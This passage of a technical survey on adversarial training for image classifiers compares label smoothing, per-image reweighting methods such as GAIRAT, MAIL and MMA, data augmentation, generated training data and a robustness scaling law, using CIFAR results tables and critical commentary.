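| Removal | 86.44 / 52.56 | 84.07 / 54.64 | 62.28 / 28.05 | 60.61 / 29.01 |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96 / 51.99 | 86.32 / 54.02 | 63.02 / 27.67 | 62.43 / 27.83 |
| Proportional smoothing | 87.13 / 54.03 | 85.36 / 55.19 | 62.95 / 29.33 | 63.32 / 29.68 |

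Uniform and proportional smoothing used almost the same average factor in three of the four columns, so the difference in robustness comes mainly from which images they smoothed. On CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, proportional smoothing also beat reducing the loss weight of hard images, which gave 53.20% robust accuracy. It raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points on the five hardest classes and 1.0 on the five easiest, so the gain didn't come from sacrificing accuracy on difficult classes.

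Too much smoothing reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, lowering s_min from 0.5 to 0.1 cut clean accuracy from 87.13% to 85.20% and robust accuracy from 54.03% to 53.92%. The method's gains are also smaller on stronger baselines. Combined with adversarial weight perturbation, the method raised robust accuracy by 0.55 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.42.

### Do softer labels improve both accuracies?

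Chen and colleagues claim that softening the labels improves both clean and robust accuracy. *Soften to Defend* (2024), which refines labels with the network's own predictions, makes the same claim. The evidence for a gain in robust accuracy is good when the soft label depends on the image, but the evidence for a gain in clean accuracy is mixed. Proportional smoothing left clean accuracy almost unchanged in three of the four CIFAR comparisons, and ADR lowered it by 1.6 points at the last checkpoint on CIFAR-100 with TRADES.

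Some of the reported gains in clean accuracy also depend on which PGD-AT checkpoint is used as the baseline. Because PGD-AT's clean accuracy usually keeps rising after its best checkpoint, a method that prevents robust overfitting can train for longer and keep the extra clean accuracy. In Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the tuned teacher had higher clean accuracy than PGD-AT at the best checkpoint (84.26% against 82.67%) but lower at the last (84.47% against 84.91%). Soft labels therefore beat early stopping on both clean and robust accuracy, but they didn't beat the clean accuracy of PGD-AT trained to the end.

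Weight averaging is a harder baseline to beat because it can improve both clean and robust accuracy without changing any labels, but softening the labels can still add to its gains. Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs with both proportional smoothing and averaging, and reached 87.14% clean and 55.91% robust accuracy, compared with 86.17% and 53.98% for smoothing alone. Chen and colleagues' two teachers with averaging reached 88.28% and 53.49%, which is 1.1 points more accurate on clean images but 2.4 points less robust than proportional smoothing with averaging.

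## Treating training images differently

PGD-AT attacks every training image with the same budget and weights them all equally in the loss. But some images can withstand a much larger attack than others, so several methods adjust the weight or the attack for each image.

Most of them judge an image by its margin, the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it:

$$d(x,y)=\min\{\|\delta\| : \text{the network misclassifies } x+\delta\}.$$

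A boundary image is one that the network classifies correctly but that lies very close to the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues set the limit at a tenth of the usual attack budget, so on CIFAR-10 a boundary image is one that an attack of 0.8/255 can make the network misclassify.

Researchers disagree about how to treat training images near the decision boundary. Some give these images more weight because they are the easiest for an attacker to get misclassified. Others use smaller perturbations on them, because a full-size attack pushes them far into another class and the network has to distort its boundary to fit them.

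Both sides think PGD-AT handles these images badly. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) measured the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images after PGD-AT with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. Some margins had grown beyond 2.5, but 37.8% were still below 0.05. That budget is five times the usual one, so the problem is probably milder in ordinary training.

### More weight near the boundary

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that networks don't have enough capacity to fit every attacked image. A ResNet-18 easily fits all the clean CIFAR-10 training images, but still misclassifies many attacked ones after 100 epochs of PGD-AT. As training continues, more images stay correctly classified throughout the attack, and their number jumps suddenly when the learning rate drops. These safe images then dominate training, which Zhang,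 Zhu and colleagues see as a cause of robust overfitting.

Their method, GAIRAT, counts the PGD steps κ needed to flip each image. The count is 0 if the network misclassifies the clean image, and K, the maximum number of steps, if the attack fails. The image's weight is

$$\omega=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big),$$

which GAIRAT then divides by the sum of the weights in the batch. The constant λ sets how many steps an image must survive before its weight falls, and a very large λ makes all weights equal. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image gets a weight of almost 1 if the network already misclassifies it, 0.5 if it takes five steps to flip, and 0.00005 if it survives all ten. A misclassified image therefore counts about 22,000 times as much as a safe one. All weights stay equal early in training, when the decision boundary means little.

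Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) objected in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* that a step count takes only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. In one example, ordinary PGD stalled and failed to flip an image in 50 steps, so GAIRAT would treat the image as safe, even though a version of PGD with momentum and adjustable step sizes flipped it in about 15.

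Their own method, MAIL, uses the network's probabilities on the attacked image x′:

$$m=p_y(x')-\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x'),\qquad \omega\propto\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(m-\beta)}}.$$

Here m is the true class's lead over the most likely wrong class, γ controls how sharply the weight changes and β sets where it changes. The two main versions of MAIL share this formula but differ considerably. The version added to PGD-AT uses γ = 10 and β = −0.5. An attacked image on the decision boundary then gets a weight of 0.007 before rescaling, compared with 0.5 for an image where a wrong class leads by 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on images that the attack has pushed well past the boundary.

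When combined with TRADES, MAIL uses γ = 2 and β = 0, so no image can have more than 7.4 times the weight of another. It applies these weights only to the KL term, so the cross-entropy on clean images is unweighted.

### Reweighting under stronger attacks

GAIRAT initially looked very successful. With a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81% at the best checkpoint and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points. Wang, Liu and colleagues then tested a ResNet-18 with several attacks:

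| Method | Clean | 100-step PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.86 | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| MAIL with PGD-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.89 | 50.60 |

GAIRAT was 5.9 points better than PGD-AT under PGD and 11.6 points worse under AutoAttack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede that GAIRAT doesn't work equally well against all attacks, and argue that nobody can expect training on one attack to protect against all others. But PGD-AT trains on the same attack and loses only four points between PGD and AutoAttack, so most of GAIRAT's drop must come from the reweighting.

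Replacing the step count with MAIL's measure removed most of the damage, but MAIL with PGD-AT was still no more robust than PGD-AT alone under AutoAttack. Adding MAIL to TRADES raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2. On a WideResNet-32-10, robust accuracy rose by only 0.5 points and clean accuracy fell by 2.4. The TRADES version may do better because its weights are milder.

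GAIRAT and MAIL also do poorly in the figures that Wang and colleagues collected, mostly from earlier papers, for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 37.7% and 39.6% respectively, compared with 49.89% for weight averaging alone. Their clean accuracy is also lower, at 78.7% and 79.5% compared with 83.5%.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) exposed the weakness by multiplying all the logits by ten while computing the attack. This scaling changes no predictions, but it lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same scaling weakened the attack on PGD-AT, whose robust accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Running PGD for 200 iterations had barely affected GAIRAT, so the usual check of adding more steps would have missed the problem.

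Hitaj and colleagues attribute this to subtle gradient masking, saying that scaling the logits gives the attack a stronger gradient. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a change in the gradient's direction is a more likely explanation. As with label smoothing, PGD may divide its push among many wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a ten-class network gives a picture of a dog a logit of 1 for dog, 0.8 for cat and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Cat has only 22% of the probability that goes to wrong classes, so most of the push is towards classes that the image is unlikely to reach. Multiplying the logits by ten raises cat's share to 99.7%, so nearly all of the push is towards the nearest wrong class.

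GAIRAT could easily produce such flat outputs. When the attack fails to make the network misclassify an image, that image's weight is close to zero, so little in training makes the network more confident about it. The C&W results fit this explanation, because that attack always targets the strongest wrong class and lowered GAIRAT's accuracy to 39.86%.

Another likely reason is that GAIRAT uses the same attack to choose the weights and to train the network. If PGD fails on an image that another attack could flip, GAIRAT almost stops training on that image, and the weakness remains. Testing with PGD then misses this weakness on similar images.

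Giving easy images more influence can fail in the same way, as the version of MLCAT that multiplies small losses did under AutoAttack.

### Smaller attacks near the boundary

Friendly adversarial training keeps all loss weights equal and shortens the attack. It comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. Their concern is that full-strength attacks push images of different classes past each other, so that the network has to separate a mixture. For each image, the procedure is:

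1. Run PGD as usual, up to a maximum number of steps.
2. When the network misclassifies the image, stop at once or after τ more steps.
3. Train on the result with the original label.

An image near the decision boundary is changed only slightly, while an image whose predicted class never changes gets the full attack. The attacks automatically grow stronger as the network becomes more robust, and stopping them early saves computation.

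In the ResNet-18 experiments of Wang, Liu and colleagues, friendly adversarial training reached 87.97% accuracy on clean images and 43.90% under AutoAttack. Compared with PGD-AT, its accuracy was 3.1 percentage points higher on clean images and 1.0 point lower under attack. On the wider network, it gained 1.9 points in clean accuracy and again lost 1.0 point in robust accuracy. This trade-off is reasonable for a user who cares mostly about clean images.

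MMA, the method of Ding and colleagues, sets each image's budget to its current margin. For an image that the network classifies correctly, MMA runs PGD to find a direction, then searches along that direction for the point where the prediction flips. It trains on that point if the distance is below a limit d_max, and stores the distance as the starting budget for the next attack on the same image. It leaves misclassified images unaltered. The full loss also includes the cross-entropy on clean images, because without it the loss became so flat around each image that it was hard to find the boundary with PGD.

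MMA trains exactly at the boundary because a small enough step that lowers the loss there must increase the margin. Lowering the loss at a fixed budget larger than the margin doesn't guarantee this, because the loss at 8/255 may fall while the boundary moves closer to the image. In the experiment with 500 training images, 20.4% had a margin below 0.05 after MMA, compared with 37.8% after PGD-AT.

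With d_max = 32/255, MMA trains with smaller perturbations than PGD-AT on images near the decision boundary and larger ones on images far from it. On CIFAR-10, this setting gave 84.36% clean accuracy and 47.18% robust accuracy at 8/255 under a large set of PGD attacks, compared with 85.14% and 46.47% for PGD-AT. MMA's advantage in robust accuracy was larger at 16/255, where it reached 18.91% against PGD-AT's 12.33%. Lowering d_max to 12/255 raised MMA's clean accuracy to 88.59% but reduced its robust accuracy at 8/255 to 43.42%.

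MMA does much worse under AutoAttack than under PGD. In the figures that Wang and colleagues collected, its robust accuracy is 37.2%, about the same as GAIRAT's. Using a smaller attack near the boundary therefore doesn't prevent a misleading PGD result.

The two approaches can also be combined. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, describe DyART, a method by Xu and colleagues that trains at the boundary as MMA does but gives small margins priority. Its penalty on a correctly classified image with margin d is

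$$\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha d}\quad\text{if } d<\gamma,\qquad 0\ \text{otherwise},$$

so an image's influence shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. Brooks and colleagues report that DyART improved on MMA, GAIRAT, MAIL and AWP. This suggests that extra weight near the boundary can work if the network doesn't have to fit full-size attacks there. However, Xu and colleagues also used weight averaging and ten million synthetic images, so the penalty may not deserve all the credit.

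### Helper images and excessive margins

A network can also lose clean accuracy because its margins are too large. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary needlessly far from training images along certain adversarial directions. If the boundary around a training picture of a dog moves far beyond the perturbation budget, the network may classify real pictures of cats as dogs. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) identifies the same problem.

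Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) limits this growth with an extra training image. The attack first finds a perturbation δ as usual. Doubling it gives the helper image x + 2δ, which lies outside the budget and needs no second attack. An ordinary network that has trained only on clean images then supplies the label, as *HALO* (2025) describes:

$$\tilde x=x+2\delta,\qquad \tilde y=\arg\max_k\, p^{\mathrm{std}}_k(x+\delta).$$

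HAT adds the cross-entropy on this pair to the TRADES loss. Suppose the original image is a dog and the ordinary network labels x + δ as a cat. The TRADES terms train the network to predict "dog" at x + δ, while the helper term trains it to predict "cat" at x + 2δ. With a budget of 8/255, the two together encourage a boundary between 8/255 and 16/255 along that direction. If the ordinary network still labels x + δ as a dog, the helper is also labelled "dog" and places no limit on the margin.

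The results Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli published with their code give HAT 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without extra data. Other researchers' TRADES runs with this network range from 79.7% to 84.0% clean and from 47.6% to 50.1% robust accuracy. HAT is more accurate than all of them on clean images and about as robust, although the size of the gain depends heavily on which run is the baseline.

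The CIFAR-100 comparison by Wang and colleagues is less favourable to HAT, which had higher clean accuracy than TRADES and PGD-AT but slightly lower robustness. With ResNet-18, HAT had 59.19% clean and 23.75% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 55.39% and 24.51% for TRADES and 56.56% and 25.02% for PGD-AT. The HAT figures come from an earlier paper and the others from new runs, so differences in training code may account for part of the gap.

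### How much boundary images matter for robustness

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether boundary images need a full-size attack. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with PGD-AT, except that they left misclassified images unaltered, as in MMA. They reduced the perturbation on boundary images from 8/255 to 0.8/255, or removed it. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable small perturbation raised clean accuracy. The same reductions on the other correctly classified images removed most of the robustness.

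RAAT first attacks each image at a tenth of the full budget. If this weak attack flips the prediction, RAAT treats the image as a boundary image and trains on the weakly attacked version. Otherwise, it trains on the full-size attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that fully attacked boundary images contain no pattern that generalises to new images, so fitting them only complicates the decision boundary. This agrees with the finding that networks learn useful clean features from hard images but almost no robust features. Because RAAT keeps boundary images in training, the network can still learn those clean features.

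The contrast between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because one group is probably much larger than the other. In the main PGD-AT runs of Wang and colleagues, 10-step PGD at the full budget flipped about 31% of the test images. If the margins of those images are spread evenly over the budget, an attack with a tenth of the budget would flip only about 3% of the test images. Changing 3% of the training images might barely affect robustness whichever images they were, whereas removing the attack from nearly all the others comes close to ordinary training. A fair control would reduce the perturbation on an equally large random sample of the other images.

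The experiment also tests only part of GAIRAT and MAIL, because it changes the size of the attack but not the weight in the loss. Wang and colleagues nevertheless draw conclusions about both. A single PGD step in GAIRAT moves each pixel value by 2/255, so many of the images that are close to the boundary by GAIRAT's measure lie outside the 0.8/255 limit. GAIRAT gives its largest weights to misclassified images, but in every condition of the experiment these were trained on without any attack. The main evidence against GAIRAT is therefore still its AutoAttack results.

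The experiment also doesn't test MMA's rule, because it trained on the other images with perturbations of 0.8/255 or less, rather than perturbations set by each image's own margin. It does support weakening the attack on the small group of images closest to the boundary, at least for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A larger network might have enough capacity to learn from full-size attacks on those images. On CIFAR-100, where classes are harder to separate, the group could be larger and matter more.

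## Augmented, generated and pretraining data

In adversarial training, a network overfits by memorising its attacked training images, which is harder when the images are more numerous and more varied. Altered copies of the training images, extra images and pretraining on a larger dataset can all add variety. On CIFAR-10, extra images have raised robust accuracy more than any change to the loss has, and have also raised clean accuracy.

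### Why robustness needs more images

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In their main model, an input is a list of d numbers and its label y is +1 or −1. The input follows a normal distribution with mean yθ, where θ is a vector, and standard deviation σ in every entry. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, while σ is of order d^{1/4}, so each entry of the input is mostly noise.

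A single labelled example (x, y) is enough for an accurate classifier. Set w = yx and predict the sign of w·x′ for a new input x′. The noise largely cancels over the d entries, so the prediction is nearly always right. But an ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, and the noise in w makes that norm large. Averaging yx over n examples shrinks the noise in each entry of w to σ/√n. The attack stops working once εσ/√n is well below 1, which requires roughly

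$$n\gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2\approx\varepsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. With one training example, the average margin is about 10,000 with a standard deviation of 2,550, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. The attack reduces the margin by about 20,300, so robust accuracy is close to zero. With 25 examples, the attack reduces the margin by about 5,800 and the standard deviation falls to about 700, so both accuracies are close to 100%.

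Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. Below about ε²√d/log d examples, any classifier's robust error is close to 50%, no better than guessing. With so few examples, the best estimate of θ has only small entries, so an attacker can subtract it from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. The learner then cannot tell the classes apart.

The need for more data depends on the type of data. In a second model, every entry is +1 or −1, and rounding each entry to the nearer value undoes any attack with ε below 1. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed for them. Rounding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

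Most of the additional examples don't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that, in the normal-distribution model, one labelled example suffices if there are enough unlabelled ones.

### Augmentation with weight averaging

Augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of the training images. The usual version pads each image, crops it back to its original size at a random position and sometimes flips it. This is the standard baseline in papers and is already a strong regulariser. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 reached 42.27% robust accuracy without augmentation and 53.66% with padding and cropping.

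In earlier tests, stronger augmentations such as Cutout and mixup had added almost nothing to early stopping. Rebuffi and colleagues made them useful by combining them with weight averaging. CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch of another and mixes the two labels, worked best. Without averaging, it gave the WideResNet a robust accuracy of about 52.5%, slightly lower than cropping did. Averaging raised CutMix by five points to 57.50% and cropping by less than one point to 54.44%.

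Weight averaging helps most when the checkpoints are equally good but make different mistakes. CutMix kept the later checkpoints good by preventing the late decline in robust accuracy. Three checkpoints from one run had about the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that the other two avoided. Longer averages therefore kept improving robust accuracy. With cropping alone, robust accuracy peaked at a decay rate of 0.9925, because longer averages included too many overfitted weights.

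These CIFAR-10 results all use weight averaging, and the robust accuracies are under AutoAttack combined with another strong attack:

| Network | Clean, cropping | Clean, CutMix | Robust, cropping | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12 | 80.57 | 50.52 | 52.28 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68 | 83.35 | 52.52 | 54.80 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 84.32 | 86.09 | 54.44 | 57.50 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 86.02 | 87.25 | 57.17 | 60.07 |

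CutMix improved the robust accuracy of every network, but it lowered the clean accuracy of the two smaller ones, probably because they lack the capacity to fit such hard images. With the largest network on CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy by 6.1 points and robust accuracy by 2.6. CutMix added only half a point of robust accuracy on SVHN, where a photograph often contains several digits and a pasted patch can be misleading.

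Mixup worked best when the blend stayed close to one of the two original images. Cutout and CutMix worked best with patches about 20 pixels wide on images 32 pixels wide. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine local detail that a robust network needs, while patching leaves it intact outside the patch.

### Augmentation without weight averaging

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, showed that a well-chosen augmentation can beat early stopping on its own. They separated two properties of an augmentation. Its diversity is the range of different versions it can make of an image. Its hardness is

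$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test images}},$$

for a network that trained without augmentation. If augmenting the test images lowers robust accuracy from 50% to 40%, the hardness is 1.25.

Greater diversity generally raised both clean and robust accuracy. Greater hardness reduced overfitting, and up to a point it raised robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy. Beyond that point, both fell. The best hardness depends heavily on the network. The best Cutout square was 8 pixels wide for a thin WideResNet-34-1 and 20 pixels wide for a PreActResNet-18. This variation may explain why earlier tests with one fixed setting found so little benefit.

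The augmentation method IDBH applies four kinds of change, each with its own probability: a flip, a crop, a change of colour or shape, and the erasure of a random rectangle. The crop, called Cropshift, is new. It removes a fixed total number of rows and columns, divided at random among the four sides, and puts what remains at a random position on a blank background. At the same hardness, Cropshift produces many more versions of an image than padding and cropping.

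With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, IDBH raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.21% to 50.74% at the best checkpoint and from 42.46% to 49.99% at the last. Its last checkpoint was 1.8 points more robust than the early-stopped baseline and had higher clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, with settings tuned for CIFAR-10, the best checkpoint gained 1.1 points of robust accuracy and 4.0 points of clean accuracy.

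Li and Spratling also combined a weaker version of IDBH with weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). These are the best checkpoints of a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| IDBH | 84.98 | 50.34 |
| IDBH with averaging | 84.18 | 51.73 |
| IDBH with AWP | 82.98 | 52.27 |
| IDBH with both | 83.42 | 52.46 |

Averaging alone added 1.4 points of robust accuracy and AWP alone added 1.9, but together they added only 2.1. Their benefits therefore mostly overlap at the best checkpoint, at least with this augmentation. With a WideResNet-34-10, the best robust accuracy was almost the same for both methods (57.70% with averaging and 57.88% with AWP), but by the end of training the averaged network had fallen to 54.10% while the AWP network still had 57.68%.

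Augmentation can also produce misleading PGD results. AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen image changes, had seemed to improve robustness greatly in earlier work. Under AutoAttack, Li and Spratling found that the last checkpoint of a model trained with it was only 0.5 points better than the early-stopped baseline. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) tested five augmentation methods and found that the newer ones improved robustness only when combined with classical changes such as flips and rotations, and reduced it when used alone.

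### Real images with predicted labels

Augmentation can only rearrange what the training images already contain. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added new images through a procedure called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to predict a label for each unlabelled image.
3. Train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss, choosing how much weight to give the unlabelled images.

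The new images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most images in that collection belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for those images and took the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each CIFAR-10 class. They excluded any image close to one in the CIFAR-10 test set.

With these 500,000 images, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest PGD attack tested. The published TRADES network, trained without extra images, had 84.9% and 55.4%. AutoAttack later lowered the self-trained network's robust accuracy to 59.53%, still well above TRADES. Ordinary training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images didn't make a network robust without adversarial training.

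In an experiment on SVHN, nearly all of the gain in robust accuracy from extra data came from the images rather than their true labels. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the 73,000 core training images. Adding 531,000 images with predicted labels raised it to 86.0%, and using their true labels instead raised it only to 86.4%.

More images brought diminishing returns on CIFAR-10, where the first 100,000 gave roughly half the gain of all 500,000. Not all the images had to be relevant, since a set in which half were random still gave a noticeable improvement.

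In the runs of Rebuffi and colleagues, adding the 500,000 images also removed robust overfitting completely.

### Generated images

Many datasets have no larger collection from which to draw extra images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (*Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, 2021) therefore trained generative models on the original training images alone and used their output as extra data. The resulting networks reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.07% for the best CutMix networks, and 33.49% on CIFAR-100, compared with 32.43%. The gain was much larger on CIFAR-10, where the generator has ten times as many real images per class to learn from.

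Generated images improve robustness even though the generator has seen only the classifier's training data. One explanation is that they fill the gaps between training images, where an ordinary training set does little to constrain the network. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic random data, drawn from a normal distribution, could improve robustness, which fits this explanation.

Better image generators raised robust accuracy further. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with up to 50 million images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image through many small steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used the same training method, which combines several regularisers and uses TRADES with β = 5, ten-step PGD attacks,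 label smoothing and weight averaging. Each of their batches of 2,048 images contained 256 originals, or one for every seven generated images.

Their largest network, a WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million generated samples and reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Another network, trained on 300 million generated images and no originals, reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy. Its training used each image only once, so memorising particular images couldn't help. A network can still overfit if the generator is poor, because it learns the generator's flaws.

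### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far this approach could go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million images from generators of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted a formula for the test loss L, which can be written as

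$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E(1+F)^{\eta},$$

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and F the FID. The fitted constants are:

| A | α | B | β | ζ | E | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.69 | 0.24 | 9.89 | 0.23 | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

L is the TRADES loss. A separate fit converts it to robust accuracy under a strong PGD attack, as 1.2575 − 0.7496L.

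For the largest network, N is 366 million, D is 500 million and F is about 1.65. The three terms are therefore 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of 73.6%. This is close to the measured 73.71%, although AutoAttack usually gives about a point less than the PGD attack used for the fit.

Most of that loss comes from the last term, which neither a larger network nor more images can reduce. With images of this quality, robust accuracy would level off at about 84%. If the images were perfect, F would be 0 and the limit would be 89.8%, which is where the study's figure of about 90% comes from. A second formula, which fits the poorest generators better, has E = 0.52 and implies a limit closer to 87%.

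Progress towards the limit would also be very slow. Halving the first term takes a network 18 times as large, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images, so halving both takes about 370 times the computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹ operations.

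That estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, and it assumes WideResNets and one training recipe. A better architecture or training method would change the constants. For example, the vision transformer that Wu, Song and colleagues trained in 2025 reached 74.97%. The formula is more reliable close to the data, where it favoured smaller networks and more images. Trained on that basis, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% with the same training computation that Wang, Pang and colleagues had used for one with 267 million.

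### Attacked images that people misclassify

To see what the limit might mean, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 try to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their largest network. If the three people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

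They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most people and the network chose the same wrong class. The others showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

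This finding weakens the usual defence of the 8/255 budget, that such small changes leave the true label intact. It also gives some support to the argument that adversarial training has label noise, since Bartoldson and colleagues show an ordinary ten-step training attack turning an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog.

The agreement between the human result and the scaling law may be partly a coincidence. People were about 25 percentage points more accurate on the unaltered versions, but still got roughly one in nine wrong. Around three of the ten points of human error therefore come from images that were already hard before the attack. The sample was also small, with only three people from the same team, and CIFAR-10's tiny images are easier to make ambiguous than large photographs.

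### Similarity between generated and test images

In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that generated images may inflate robust accuracy. They compared images by their features and found that large generated sets are much closer to the test set than the original training set is. The test images with the closest generated matches benefited most from the generated data. Training on only the closest 1% of generated images gave robustness comparable to training on the full set. They conclude that networks in effect train on near-duplicates of the test images.

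Good coverage would also produce close matches. A set of 50 million images is a thousand times as large as CIFAR-10's training set, so it should contain a closer match for almost any picture of a cat, whether or not that picture is in the test set. The 1% result doesn't show that a random 1% would do as well, because the images were selected for their similarity to the test set. One per cent of 50 million is also 500,000 images, the number that Carmon and colleagues used for a large gain. They had removed images close to the test set, so robustness can improve a great deal without obvious near-duplicates.

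New test photographs would help separate leakage from coverage. If the generated set is closer to the benchmark's test images than to new photographs of the same kind, information about the test set has leaked into it. If it is equally close to both, and the gain in robust accuracy is as large on the new photographs, the benefit comes from coverage. A simpler check is to select the closest 1% of generated images using separate validation images, then measure robust accuracy on the test set. Deleting the generated images nearest to the test set wouldn't settle the question, because it would also reduce coverage around the test images.

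### Pretrained networks

In pretraining, a network trains on a larger dataset before being fine-tuned on the smaller one. In 2019, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika did adversarial training on ImageNet before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Li and Spratling list the resulting network at 54.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.5 points above early-stopped PGD-AT on a WideResNet-34-10. Its clean accuracy was also about two points higher. This is a much smaller gain than the one from 500,000 images that resemble CIFAR-10.

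Starting from a network that has had only ordinary pretraining takes less compute, but such a network has no robustness, so fine-tuning has to supply all of it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) proposes SAFT, a method that changes only a small share of the weights. SAFT first runs one epoch of adversarial training and adds up the size of each weight's gradient. It then selects the 5% of weights with the largest totals, searching only the network's main layers, and fine-tunes those while the rest keep their pretrained values.

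They compared SAFT with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The network is ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full fine-tuning | 85.04 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | LoRA | 79.51 | 38.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAFT | 82.55 | 41.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | Full fine-tuning | 64.14 | 22.58 |
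| CIFAR-100 | LoRA | 60.78 | 19.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | SAFT | 62.60 | 21.80 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Full fine-tuning | 58.82 | 14.92 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LoRA | 55.53 | 4.89 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SAFT | 54.40 | 14.34 |

The choice of which weights to train matters. On CIFAR-10, training a random 5% of the weights gave 52.32% clean accuracy and 11.92% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 82.55% and 44.41% for SAFT. SAFT also used about 1 GiB less memory than full fine-tuning, which needed 6.6 GiB, but it was no faster because it still computes every gradient.

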